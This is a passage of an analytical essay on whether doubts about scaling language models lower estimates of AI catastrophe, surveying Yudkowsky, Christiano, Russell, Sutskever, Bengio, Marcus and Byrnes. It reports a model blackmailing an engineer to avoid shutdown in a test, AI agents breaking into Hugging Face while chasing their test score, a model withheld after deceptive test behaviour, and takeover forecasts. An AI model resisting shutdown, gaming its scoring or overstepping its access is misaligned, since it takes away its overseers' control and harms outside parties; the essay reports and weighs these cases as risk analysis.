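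Large models have changed the third premise, that it is difficult to state what people want, more than the other two. In 2023 Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, argued that MIRI's researchers had once treated producing any function that ranks outcomes roughly as people would as very hard. GPT-4 does this fairly well, and anyone can use it. If somebody asks it whether to cure a disease by killing the patients, its answer is no, with an explanation. Barnett thought MIRI should acknowledge that part of the problem had turned out easier than it expected.

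Yudkowsky replied that MIRI had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, and that the difficulty was getting it to care about them. His early writing partly supports him, since in 2001 he already thought a machine could learn to recognize turning the solar system into computers as a bad outcome. But Barnett meant that people would have a usable statement of their values outside the powerful machine, and they now have something like one. He was not arguing that earlier writers expected machines to be ignorant of human values.

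How much that helps depends on how the model is used. Suppose a language model judges plans and is wrong about one in a thousand. That is excellent for everyday use. But if a powerful planner searches a million plans for the one the model rates highest, the model will misjudge about a thousand of them, and the top-rated plan may well be one of those. The premise still applies, but it is weaker than it was, which lowers the danger.

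### Premises that leaned on a breakthrough

Other premises seemed natural when people expected AGI to come from a missing insight. Large models have cast doubt on all of them, but what this implies about the danger differs by premise.

| Premise | Have large models weakened it? | Effect on the danger if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Ability jumps suddenly | Partly | Lower, because people get more warning |
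| A small team gets there alone | Yes | Mixed: there are fewer places to watch, but rivals may race |
| AGI needs little computing power | Yes, for the first AGI | Lower before it exists, higher afterwards |
| Somebody writes the objective by hand | Yes | Mixed: literal-minded errors become less likely, but goals become harder to inspect |
| The machine has had no training on human behaviour | Yes | Lower, if the training shapes its goals |
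| There are no weaker versions to test | Yes | Lower, if weaker versions fail in the same ways |

In his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", Christiano argued against the premise that AI progress would come in a sudden jump. He expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. He called this a slow takeoff, but doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with about 3 per cent now. His main reason was that someone will probably build and use an AI that is mediocre at improving AI before anyone builds one that is excellent at it.

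Yudkowsky had long pointed to human ancestors as a counterexample, since a fairly small change from an ape's brain led to spaceflight. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for skill at technology, so easy improvements remained. He argued that engineers work directly on making AI useful, so they would already have made the easy improvements.

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about this again in conversations that MIRI published in late 2021. In one, they discussed EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari video games from about two hours of play. Yudkowsky said that the result, if true, falsified Christiano's view as applied to modern AI, because it was a large gain in an area where DeepMind had already made a serious effort. Two weeks earlier, he had noted a small piece of evidence for Christiano's view. EfficientZero shows that a well-funded laboratory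 can miss a large improvement. It is weaker evidence about takeoff, because Christiano defines takeoff by changes in the whole economy, which an advance in learning video games need not affect.

Giving up the premise of a sudden leap does not remove all the danger. Christiano argued that a slower takeoff means AI begins to transform the world earlier, since it has large effects before anyone has a superintelligence. In 2019, Tom Adamczewski objected that the case for concern had changed without much notice. Bostrom's version had relied on one system leaping ahead of everyone else. Newer versions dropped the leap and kept the conclusion, but nobody had set them out at similar length or criticised them as thoroughly. Christiano had begun to set one out that year, in a post about people gradually losing control as machines pursue goals that are easy to measure, but it was much shorter than a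 book. Adamczewski was right that an argument with a different premise needs its own examination.

The success of large models weakened the argument that a small team with little computing power could build a superhuman intelligence. Yudkowsky once thought that a substantial fraction of the 1996 Internet would be enough for one. GPT-3 took about 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, and later models took far more, so only rich companies and states can now compete to build the most advanced models. Governments can find and inspect the large data centres this requires more easily than they could find a small team of programmers.

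The same expense creates a different problem after training. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, or 3.5 × 10¹¹ for GPT-3, so its owner could produce nearly 300 billion tokens with as many operations as it took to train. Whoever trains the first AGI at great expense will therefore have enough computers to run very many copies of it at once. Competition also makes it harder to be careful. Yudkowsky told Harris that he feared a careful version of AGI might take two years longer than a careless one. A team working alone could choose to wait, but several rivals would each have a reason not to.

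Russell's examples mostly concern machines whose makers write down a goal and leave something out. Engineers choose only the score used to train a large model and don't state its goals. A machine that destroys the world by taking a badly worded instruction literally is therefore a poor description of the present risk.

Yudkowsky told Sam Harris that he had never been concerned about someone telling an AI to make paperclips, as in the popular version of the story, because people at Google would not be that foolish. In his original version, a machine ends up with a worthless goal because its makers do not know how to give it a particular one. Large models fit the original version better. They also lack the editable utility function that MIRI's shutdown-button proposals required.

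"AI is easy to control", a 2023 essay by the machine-learning researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, argued that developers have far more power over a neural network than parents or governments have over a person. Developers can read every number inside the network, and training adjusts all of them towards the behaviour it rewards. Belrose and Pope also argued that a model trained on human text is repeatedly exposed to human values before it is capable enough to be dangerous. They put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1 per cent.

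MIRI's 2018 remark about opacity is a partial answer, because a developer can read billions of numbers without knowing what they mean. Belrose and Pope could reply that gradient descent works without anyone reading the numbers. Human text also contains much lying and ambition, and further reinforcement learning may make a model less like the people it imitates. Belrose and Pope's argument also offers little reassurance to a scaling doubter who expects AGI to come from a method that doesn't begin with human text.

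In June 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, and Christiano answered with a list of agreements and disagreements. Christiano agreed that AI could permanently take control from humanity, and that it could go from doing a small minority of intellectual work to a large majority within a few years. But he thought Yudkowsky conflated two claims: that people will have only one chance with the first system able to overpower them, and that they can learn nothing from the systems before it. Christiano thought the first might well be true, but that the second did not follow from it.

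Christiano's research plan depended on starting with a weak AI that was not pursuing anything harmful. Researchers would combine many copies of it to answer harder questions, train a stronger AI on the answers, and repeat. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky objected that a crowd of not very bright agents could produce great understanding only by carrying out the steps of a more intelligent mind that none of them understood. Christiano answered that misalignment comes from particular pressures in training, so researchers can try to avoid those pressures at every step.

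Large models have supplied the weaker versions, and researchers can now study deception and reward-seeking in real systems. This may not be enough, because researchers cannot fully determine from tests of weak systems why a model behaves well. It might have good goals, or it might be able to tell that it is being tested and not yet be able to gain anything by misbehaving. Garfinkel would answer that clumsy attempts at deception should come before skilled ones, giving engineers a chance to notice. That is plausible if ability grows in small steps, so this premise is closely tied to the one about sudden jumps.

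### Lower estimates from gradual progress

People who expect AGI to come gradually from present methods often think AGI more likely than scaling doubters do, but some of them think it less likely to be disastrous. The forum discussion *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us* puts MIRI's leaders' estimates of the chance of disaster above 90 per cent, and those of Christiano and Rohin Shah, another long-standing safety researcher, much lower. The source is informal, but it is consistent with Christiano's own 2023 estimate of about a 22 per cent chance of an AI takeover.

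These two beliefs affect the overall estimate in opposite directions, so a doubter who expects AGI to arrive suddenly can still reach a higher figure than a believer in gradual scaling. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about the speed of progress, but also about how far training can shape a system's goals and how much weaker systems can help. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* reports that many of his disagreements with MIRI are messy and that nobody has yet made them precise. Christiano's estimate is high by the standards of any other technology, and he reached it without assuming a sudden jump, a secret project or a missing idea.

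## Warnings from researchers who doubt scaling, 2023–2026

### Russell on the plateau and the bubble

Christiano took seriously the possibility that known methods would be enough to reach AGI. Several well-known researchers have continued to doubt that they are since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and some of them have become more worried about AI in that time.

Russell is the clearest case. He said in Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* (2025) that the gains from scaling had been "incremental and expensive" since soon after GPT-4. He thought the companies had invested too much to admit a mistake and could only carry on. Whitworth's *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* reported in December 2025 that Russell thought language models might have nearly reached a plateau, because their makers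 had used up the high-quality text. The evening before, Russell had marked a couple of student papers that he believed AI had written, and found them "rubbish". That is poor evidence of a plateau, since he probably wouldn't have spotted a well-written AI paper.

In October 2025 he signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. Altman and Amodei, who run OpenAI and Anthropic, did not sign. A scaling doubter can consistently sign the statement because it sets a condition for building superintelligence and contains no forecast of when anyone could build it. Russell took the same position in September 2026, when Amodei proposed slowing the pace of development. He told NDTV that slowing down was like driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60, and that he wanted a barrier that a system could pass only after its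 makers had shown it to be safe.

He told Whitworth that the AI investment bubble had a 75 per cent chance of bursting, and gave Sinha the same figure for the failure of the companies' present push towards AGI. Both forecasts concern this round of investment, and he still expects somebody to build AGI eventually. If this round fails, he expects a "mini ice age" of about a decade in AI research, which he hopes people would use to redirect the technology towards safe systems.

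Even for the present push, Russell's doubt about scaling makes little difference to what he thinks governments should do. He told Whitworth that an acceptable chance of human extinction would be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. If the push has a 25 per cent chance of success, and AGI would then have a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction, the lowest of the estimates Russell attributes to company heads, the risk is 2.5 per cent. That is 2.5 million times the higher of his two limits. Someone certain that the push would succeed would put the risk at 10 per cent, or 10 million times that limit. Doubt about scaling therefore lowers the estimated risk to a quarter, which is still far too high by Russell's standard. The least reliable number in this calculation is the 10 per cent, which is an executive's guess with no method behind it.

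### Circuits and programs

Russell's main technical objection is that the field trains circuits when it should be looking for ways to learn programs. He made it at length on Anirudh Suri's podcast in February 2026. Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell* (2026), an unofficial summary, quotes him as saying that the field is stuck in a "fundamentally impoverished" paradigm and has used scaling to pretend that its limits do not exist. Hindustan Times' *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of $3 trillion AI bubble* gives a milder version, saying that the field is "stuck in a paradigm" of training circuits and that programs would need much less energy and data.

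A circuit is a fixed arrangement of connected elements in which a signal passes through each layer once. A program can repeat a step as many times as the input requires and store results along the way.

Suppose the task is to decide whether a row of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. A program can read the row from left to right, keep one bit of memory and flip it at every 1. The same few lines work for a row of any length. Now take a circuit with only two layers, in which each element of the first layer detects a pattern and the second layer reports whether any of the patterns is present. Changing a single digit always changes the answer, so no pattern can cover more than one row, and the circuit needs a separate element for every row with an odd number of 1s:

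| Length of the row | Elements needed in the first layer |
|---|---|
| 10 | 512 |
| 20 | 524,288 |
| 30 | 536,870,912 |

In general, the number is 2ⁿ⁻¹ for a row of length *n*. Russell had this kind of problem in mind when he told Live Science that a circuit can represent some concepts only as "a glorified lookup table", which takes vast amounts of data to fill and leaves gaps. The example exaggerates how many elements real neural networks need, since they have many layers and more versatile elements. A deeper circuit needs far fewer elements because it can combine the digits two at a time, but it still handles rows only up to a fixed length.

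Russell cites the game of Go as evidence from practice. In 2023 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program that normally beats the best professionals. He got it to form a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, and the program did not respond to the danger until it was too late. A programmer could define a connected group by repeatedly applying one rule, that neighbouring stones of the same colour belong together. KataGo's network had apparently learned something that worked for ordinary shapes but failed for rings. Russell's claim that ordinary players can "easily" beat such programs omits that other researchers had first trained a program to find the weakness.

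Russell explained why nobody trains programs, despite their advantages over networks, in ERR Novaator's *TI pioneer*, an Estonian interview from November 2026. A small change to a program usually stops it from working, so engineers cannot improve it gradually, as they can a network. He wondered whether somebody could invent a more robust programming language, in which small changes to the code would bring small improvements.

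The objection is much weaker against current language models than against a single pass through a network. A model that writes out its reasoning runs the network once for each token and can use the text it has already written as memory. It can solve the problem of the 0s and 1s by keeping a written tally. It can also write the short program described above and run it on a computer. Together, the model and the computer can calculate anything that a program can, within the limits of time and memory, even though the network is still a circuit.

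The remaining part of Russell's objection concerns learning. According to Stellar Moments' summary, a person may learn from four or five examples what a current system needs four or five billion to learn. A model that writes a good program for one task also does not keep it unless someone saves the program or trains the model on it. These are serious inefficiencies, but an inefficient learner might still reach AGI if its owners can pay for enough data and computing power. Systems that write programs could also help researchers search for the more efficient method that Russell thinks is missing.

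### Whether Russell changed his mind in 2026

In February Russell rejected the idea that scaling language models would lead to AGI. He also rejected it for the newer reasoning models, which work through many steps before they answer. In June he recorded a podcast with the historian Nils Gilman. Gardels quotes Russell as saying there that reasoning models "in principle, have no formal limits" (*AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Noema magazine).

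The two statements are compatible. A model that can write any number of intermediate steps has no formal limit on what it can calculate, but its training may still fail to teach it the right steps. Russell had conceded that the strictest version of the circuits objection does not apply to these systems, without saying that scaling them would be enough.

Gardels also writes that Russell thinks AI has crossed a threshold beyond which a system can achieve its objectives whether or not people share them. Russell's quoted claims are more limited. He described a "loss-of-control transition", after which people no longer have a say in what happens. He also described an earlier transition, when the time left before loss of control becomes shorter than the time needed to solve the control problem. He said most of the people he talks to think the earlier transition has already passed.

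If loss of control is ten years away and a solution would take fifteen, the earlier transition has already happened, even though nobody has built the dangerous machine and building it may require ideas nobody has had. Someone who thinks several breakthroughs are missing can consistently accept this. The claim is also hard to check, because nobody knows how far away loss of control is or how long a solution would take.

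Gardels links Russell's remarks to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Gilman writes in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl* that the remarks were recorded in June, so the attack cannot have influenced them.

Reports of his appearance at a conference in Delhi on 14 November differ on a more important point, whether he gave his own forecast for AGI. In Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive*, he says that AGI is one to four years away, and Hindustan Times' *Imitation learning could give AI self-preservation instinct* gives nearly the same figure. In the fullest account, Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*, he attributes a range of 2027 to 2030 to the heads of the AI companies. He adds that they see more of the latest models than he does and that he does not know where the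 leading edge is. Those years were one to four years away in November 2026, so the shorter reports probably presented other people's estimates as his own forecast.

His opinion of existing systems rose during the year. In February he said that the productivity gains from AI in software engineering might be illusory. In NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*, from late November, he said that AI systems "are already better mathematicians than all the math professors". But in the Estonian interview that month, he still argued for programs over circuits and suggested that the older technology might be the right direction after all. On this record, he has changed his emphasis and his view of what current systems can do, but has not withdrawn his claim that scaling alone is insufficient.

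His explanation of the danger has shifted further. In "Human Compatible" the main problem was a machine with a fixed objective that leaves something out. In February 2026 he told an audience in New Delhi that training language models on vast amounts of text is "intrinsically unsafe", as Mint reported. In November he explained that the people who wrote the text wanted to stay alive, get rich and gain power, so systems that learn by imitating them, which he called "imitation humans", are likely to acquire the same objectives.

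Omohundro argued that a machine protects itself in order to achieve its goal. Russell has more recently suggested that it may protect itself because people do. He said "we know for a fact" that current systems have a strong instinct for self-preservation, and cited tests in which a model blackmailed the engineer who was going to shut it down. Anthropic ran a test of this kind in 2025, but its researchers had deliberately left the model little choice except to blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. The test shows that a model can behave this way, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use, or whether the cause is an instinct, reasoning about a goal or the imitation of familiar stories.

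If Russell is right about imitation, present methods are inherently dangerous, and the chance of catastrophe is high even if AGI comes from scaling. He therefore worries about scaling, which he does not expect to produce AGI, as well as about the routes he thinks might.

### Sutskever: a return to research

Ilya Sutskever's doubts carry particular weight because he helped make scaling succeed. He was OpenAI's chief scientist when it built GPT-3, and he left in 2024 to found the company Safe Superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling. He thought the field was now returning to research, with much bigger computers. He did not believe another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

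Sutskever's reason was that models are much worse than people at generalising, or applying what they have learned to new situations. A model can do very well on a hard programming test and then get stuck in ordinary work. It fixes one bug and introduces a second, and when the user points out the second, it brings back the first. Sutskever compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and he thought that current models were like a more extreme version of the first.

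Sutskever guessed that a system that could learn as well as a person, and then become superhuman, was 5 to 20 years away. He thought it could start without knowing everything. Its owners could put many copies to work in different jobs, where each would learn as a new employee does, and then combine what the copies had learned. People cannot merge their minds in this way. The result might amount to a superintelligence even if the system never rewrote its own program, so this scenario does not need the self-improvement in Good's argument.

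Sutskever attributed the danger to how powerful such a system would be, and said it would be good if somebody could limit the power of the strongest ones. He also connected the danger to his doubt about scaling. Aligning an AI is hard partly because what it learns about human values may fail in unfamiliar situations, and he suggested that this might be another case of poor generalisation. If so, the missing idea would make machines both more capable and easier to align.

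A machine that generalises well would understand what people want in more situations, but this would leave open Yudkowsky's old problem of how to make it act on that understanding. Sutskever also has an interest in the claim that ideas now matter more than scale, because his company has much less computing power than its largest rivals. Even so, users of these models in 2025 could themselves observe the failures he described.

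### Bengio: from missing pieces to expected progress

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, had milder doubts about scaling. In March 2023 he and Edward Hu published an essay arguing that bigger versions of existing models would not reason reliably. They proposed dividing a system into a model of how the world works and a separate large network that uses that model to answer questions.

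Two months later, in an essay called "How Rogue AIs May Arise", he based his concern on two hypotheses. One is that human-level intelligence is possible in a machine because the brain is a biological machine. The other is that a computer that could learn as well as people do would soon surpass them, because it can read far more and exchange information with other computers very quickly. If both are true, somebody could build a superintelligent system that pursues its own goals, which would be dangerous if those goals did not include human well-being. Neither hypothesis involves scale, so his criticism of existing models did not weaken the argument.

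Bengio had expected human-level AI to take decades or longer, but after using ChatGPT and seeing GPT-4, he thought it might take between 5 and 20 years. He could still think that these models lacked something needed for human-level AI, because they had come so far without it that the goal seemed closer.

By January 2026 he was hardly a doubter. In *‘We could hit a wall’* (2026), an article about the financial risk of AI investment, he called a stall in progress "a minority scenario" and thought it more likely that "we continue to move forward". Progress could continue through new ideas as well as larger models, so this is not quite the scaling hypothesis. But his view was closer to that of the AI companies than to that of Russell, who in the same winter gave their effort a 75 per cent chance of failure.

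Bengio is now researching a different design, which he calls Scientist AI. It would estimate how likely statements are to be true and would have no goals of its own. Engineers could use it to check the actions of other AI systems. He also thinks it could reason better than current models, because it would work out what causes what. He therefore hopes the new method would be both safer and more capable than the present one. However, people can turn a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action is most likely to achieve a goal. Bengio proposes including safety in the question, but this works only as well as the system's estimates of what is safe.

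### Marcus: danger from mediocre machines

In March 2023, Gary Marcus published an essay called "AI risk ≠ AGI risk". His concern was "mediocre AI", meaning unreliable systems that very many people use and that have wide access to the world. He still thought that language models had little to do with AGI, and he did not see rapid self-improvement as an immediate possibility. That same month, he, Russell and Bengio signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training more powerful systems.

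An AI system that lacks intelligence can still do harm if it has enough access and acts often enough. If one in a million of its actions is harmful and companies let it take a billion actions a day, it does harm a thousand times a day. Criminals can also use an unreliable system, because a fraudster who sends a million messages does not need all of them to be convincing.

Unlike Russell and Bengio, who are worried despite their doubts about existing models, Marcus is worried partly because of his. He expects accidents because he thinks larger models will keep making things up and reasoning badly. If scaling made the models reliable, there would be fewer such accidents, although criminals would have better tools. He has generally considered extinction unlikely and lesser catastrophes much more plausible.

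Marcus's view of scaling has changed little. In his February 2025 article, he argued that letting models reason for longer would help mainly in mathematics and programming, where companies can generate a lot of training data and check answers automatically. He did not expect longer reasoning to work well in the open-ended real world.

In June 2026, Marcus compared two forecasts by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*. Hassabis had just said that AGI would come in about 2030, give or take a year. In January he had put it 5 to 10 years away and defined it as a system with every human cognitive ability, including the ability to invent a theory like general relativity or a new style of painting. Marcus sided with the January version and wrote that nobody would see AGI this decade. Even the forecast he preferred, however, runs from 2031 to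 2036. If it is right, AGI could be only five years away, and a government that wanted to prepare would have to start now.

### Yudkowsky and Soares: no need to know the route

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that engineers grow a modern AI through training, and that nobody designs or understands the result. They reuse Yudkowsky's analogy with evolution to argue that such a system will end up with goals nobody chose. Soares also discussed the contrast between "grown" and "crafted" systems on the podcast Clearer Thinking.

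In the book's online supplement, they treat it as an open question whether language models will be enough for superintelligence, and point out that researchers have repeatedly got past obstacles by inventing something new, such as the transformer or training for reasoning. The book's story of how the world might end reflects this uncertainty. Its fatal AI, Sable, resembles a present-day reasoning model, but it also has a long-term memory, reasons in numbers instead of words, and becomes more capable when it runs on more machines at once. These additions are fairly modest and need no new theory of intelligence.

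Their conclusion covers a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques". That probably includes any method that grows a system through training, even many that a scaling doubter would call a conceptual breakthrough. It excludes methods that let engineers understand and choose a machine's goals. The dispute about scaling therefore matters to their argument mainly because the missing idea might bring that kind of understanding with it. They think researchers are far more likely to find a way to make AI stronger than to make it understandable.

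Russell disagrees with them. He told Whitworth that an AI could be both superintelligent and safe, by a "long, narrow, difficult" path that the industry was not following. By October 2026 he may have become less confident. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* attributes the view in its title to him. The article is about OpenAI's decision not to release a model that had behaved deceptively in tests. Russell's two views are compatible, since he could think that a difficult path exists but might turn out to be closed.

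### The capability evidence of 2026

Most of these doubts date from before the summer of 2026, and test results since then have made several of them harder to hold.

ARC-AGI-3 is the most relevant test, because it measures something close to the ability Sutskever thought was missing. A system has to play unfamiliar games without instructions and work out the rules and the goal by experiment. People can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, released it in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July. On 3 September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one set-up and 99.9 per cent in another.

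Astra's two scores differ because each came from a different harness, the software that connects a model to the test. A harness shows the model the state of the game, passes on its moves and determines what it can still see of earlier moves. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's Standard harness, which works the same way for every company's model, so that is the score to compare with other models' scores. It scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long game. The 37-point difference is larger than the gain from July to September.

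Both believers in scaling and doubters can find support in this result. Astra far outperformed the earlier models without any publicly known new theory of intelligence, but a large part of its best score depended on how engineers managed its memory, which is neither additional scale nor a conceptual breakthrough. The result most weakens the claim that systems of this general kind cannot learn an unfamiliar task from a little experience. However, it comes from a single test made up of games, and a company that knows what the games are like can train its models on similar ones.

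In mathematics the change was just as large. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems published by Epoch AI, an institute that tracks progress in AI. The best score was about 5 per cent when the set appeared in July 2025. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and removed some from the set. But the corrections cannot explain the rise, because even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, the 2025 score would have been less than 9 per cent on the rest.

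In November, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a problem Yudkowsky had used in 2001 as an example of a harmless-sounding request. The proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It was 17.4 million lines long at first, and Anthropic later used Claude to reduce it to 76,000.

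Marcus had allowed for progress in mathematics because answers there are easy to check, so these results do not refute his prediction about the open-ended world. Solving a famous problem is also different from inventing general relativity. The results fit less well with Russell's 2019 claim that a big network with big data could not produce the kind of cumulative theory that modern physics depends on. A long proof builds on intermediate results, so a system that can produce one has at least part of the ability Russell thought was missing. He has acknowledged this by ranking AI systems above mathematics professors.

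Evidence from AI research itself was more favourable to the doubters, at least until the autumn. In September Anthropic found no sustained twofold speed-up of its research, although it estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the work, up from under 1 per cent in February. The two findings are compatible, because even if that 26 per cent took no time at all and the rest took as long as before, research would speed up only by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35. The 26 per cent is also uncertain, because Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude contributed.

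That finding may already be out of date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reported in November that a new study by METR, which measures what AI systems can do, had led many people to bring their forecasts forward. One of them, Christiano, now thought AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause. This is one expert's forecast, not a measurement, but it comes from someone who had long argued that takeoff would be slower than Yudkowsky expected.

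All of this bears on whether present methods can reach AGI, the first term in the estimate of risk. A doubter who gives scaling a 10 per cent chance of reaching AGI, another route a 40 per cent chance if scaling fails, and catastrophe a 20 per cent chance given AGI would estimate the risk at 9.2 per cent. If the results of 2026 persuade them to raise the first number to 50 per cent, the chance of AGI by any route becomes 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.40, or 70 per cent, and the estimate of risk rises to 14 per cent, even though their view of how AGI would behave has not changed.

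The test scores also give these researchers no reason to change their view of the risk. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 shows that a system can work out the goal of a game, but not what it would do with goals of its own. Orthogonality, instrumental convergence and the difficulty of specifying what people want are claims about how a capable machine would use its abilities. People who stop doubting scaling because of these results have no new answer to those claims and less time to find one.

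The attack on Hugging Face provides some of the missing evidence about behaviour. METR's investigators concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their test was scored. Nobody had asked them to break into another company, but doing so helped them pursue a goal their makers had given them. Omohundro had predicted this kind of behaviour in 2008, for a machine built by any method. The attack also fits Marcus's warning, because the agents did harm while being nowhere near superintelligent.

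## Steven Byrnes's case that the next method will be more dangerous

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now researches AI safety at the Astera Institute, doubts scaling at least as firmly as Russell does and puts the risk far higher than most believers in scaling do. He expects somebody to replace language models with brain-like AGI, his name for future AI that learns with algorithms similar to the human brain's. When the podcaster Liron Shapira pressed him for a probability of doom in *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly* (2026), he reluctantly picked 90 per cent.

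Someone who gave scaling no chance could reach that figure only by giving another method at least a 90 per cent chance of producing AGI and putting the chance of catastrophe given AGI at 90 per cent or more. Byrnes argued for both in two long posts in June 2025. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that a new method will arrive and that takeoff will then be sudden, and *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that the resulting system will be misaligned unless somebody invents a way to prevent it. He guessed that more than 95 per cent of people working on AI safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. He says he disagrees with them but does not defend his view, so the posts are mostly about what follows if he is right.

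### The cortex as an existence proof

Byrnes counts a system as AGI if it can write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars of revenue a year with no human help. Groups of people do this kind of thing without help from any cleverer species, so some algorithm can do it. He thinks language models use the wrong one.

Byrnes looks for the right method in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He thinks it is more or less a single learning algorithm, repeated across about 100 million similar units with roughly six layers of cells each, which starts with random connections and learns from experience. The whole brain's design has to fit in the genome, which is rather small, and evolution had little time to change it after the human line split from the chimpanzees'. People with that one design invented farming, science and rockets, which have no obvious connection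 with life on the savannah. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found yet. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of what the six layers do. If one of these theories were correct and complete, somebody could turn it into a program that does what people do, but the existing simulations are only toy models.

The brain shows that a machine could have general intelligence, as Bengio also argued, but it is weaker evidence that the brain's algorithm is very different from the ones engineers already use. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* replied that brains cannot do backpropagation in its usual form, so researchers might fail to recognise a familiar algorithm in the cortex. The commenter deferred to the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who has written that machine learning has already uncovered many of the cortex's secrets. Another commenter,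 who had modelled the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, thought that the cortex does roughly what a transformer does and that language models lack the deeper structures. If so, AGI might be a language model with some additions. Byrnes answered a similar suggestion by saying that AI researchers already know about the brain's other components and use them wherever they help.

The first of these commenters also pointed out that several newer network designs, such as Mamba and RWKV, match the transformer without clearly beating it. That looks like a shared limit that only more scale could move. Another reader replied that the limit might come from the overall approach. This seems right, because engineers train all these networks to predict text, so their similar results are weak evidence about a method that learns in some other way. But the results don't support the idea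 that such a method exists.

An older objection, which Byrnes associates with Christiano, is that someone would already have found such a valuable algorithm. Byrnes concedes that profitable technologies rarely come from a sudden breakthrough that could have happened years earlier, but he offers a few exceptions, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He also cites the Riemann Hypothesis, which remained unproven despite a million-dollar prize, to argue that a problem can go unsolved for a long time and still turn out to have an elegant solution.

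### Imitation and its ceiling

Byrnes distrusts language models because of the way they learn. When a model learns to predict text, what it observes turns directly into what it does. *Foom & Doom 2* points out that people have no such mechanism. Someone who hears a baffling remark usually says "huh?" rather than repeating it. People copy each other only when they want to. A teenager may take up skateboarding because an admired friend does it, or avoid it because an enemy does.

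Learning by imitation makes a model very capable quickly, because people have already discovered what it learns. Byrnes thinks imitation also naturally limits the model to existing human knowledge, and that it is unclear how to get much further. He contrasts this with Nicaraguan Sign Language, which children created despite growing up without a grammatical language around them, whereas a language model trained on text with no grammar would not invent one.

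The example shows that children and language models learn differently. It does not show how far a model can go once it has learned from people, especially if its makers then train it in other ways. Byrnes thinks that this later training adds little, and illustrates the point with partly made-up chances that a model will produce a difficult mathematical proof:

| Stage of training | Chance of a correct proof |
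|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| Predicting text | 0.1% |
| Feedback on which answers people prefer | 1% |
| Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers | 30% |

Predicting text improves the odds by 47 factors of ten, and the two later stages together improve them by about two and a half. By this measure, imitation supplies 95 per cent of the ability, a little less than the 99 per cent Byrnes claims. But the measure overstates the importance of imitation. The later stages raise the success rate from one in a thousand attempts to three in ten, which turns a model that is useless to a mathematician into a very useful one.

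### Past the human level

Byrnes does not expect an AI that learns from scratch to slow down near the human level, as one that learns by imitating people might. His analogy is AlphaZero, DeepMind's more general successor to AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero also learned from scratch, starting with random moves. Getting such a program to play like a skilled person takes a lot of effort, but then making it far better than any person takes very little more.

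He expects the same of brain-like AGI. Anything that could stop it short of superintelligence would, he thinks, also stop it from doing useful intellectual work in the first place. Once it can understand things as well as a person, its owners can give it more neurons, run it faster, copy it and combine what the copies have learned. He gives these figures in *Foom & Doom 1*, all of them guesses:

| | Byrnes's guess | What he concludes |
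|---|---|---|
| Hardware to train a human-level system | About one gaming graphics card | Watching large data centres will help only a little |
| Research needed to get from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence | 0–30 person-years | There will be hardly any weaker versions to test |
| Calendar time for the same step | 0–2 years | AI will arrive too late to help with its own safety |
| Time until AGI | Probably 5–25 years | Safety research has to start now |

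Byrnes calls the new method "seemingly irrelevant" because it does nothing impressive that language models cannot already do, so only a few enthusiasts care about it. Thirty person-years is the work of fifteen people for two years. Byrnes contrasts this with AI 2027, a well-known scenario in which language models gradually take over AI research. He says that scenario requires millions of person-years to cross the same gap.

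In Bostrom's terms, Byrnes thinks recalcitrance will be low once somebody has the right method, so progress will be fast even if effort does not grow. The takeoff he expects therefore doesn't depend on a machine improving itself. He thinks Yudkowsky overemphasizes self-improvement, because an AI that is already better than people at AI research has the general competence that makes it dangerous.

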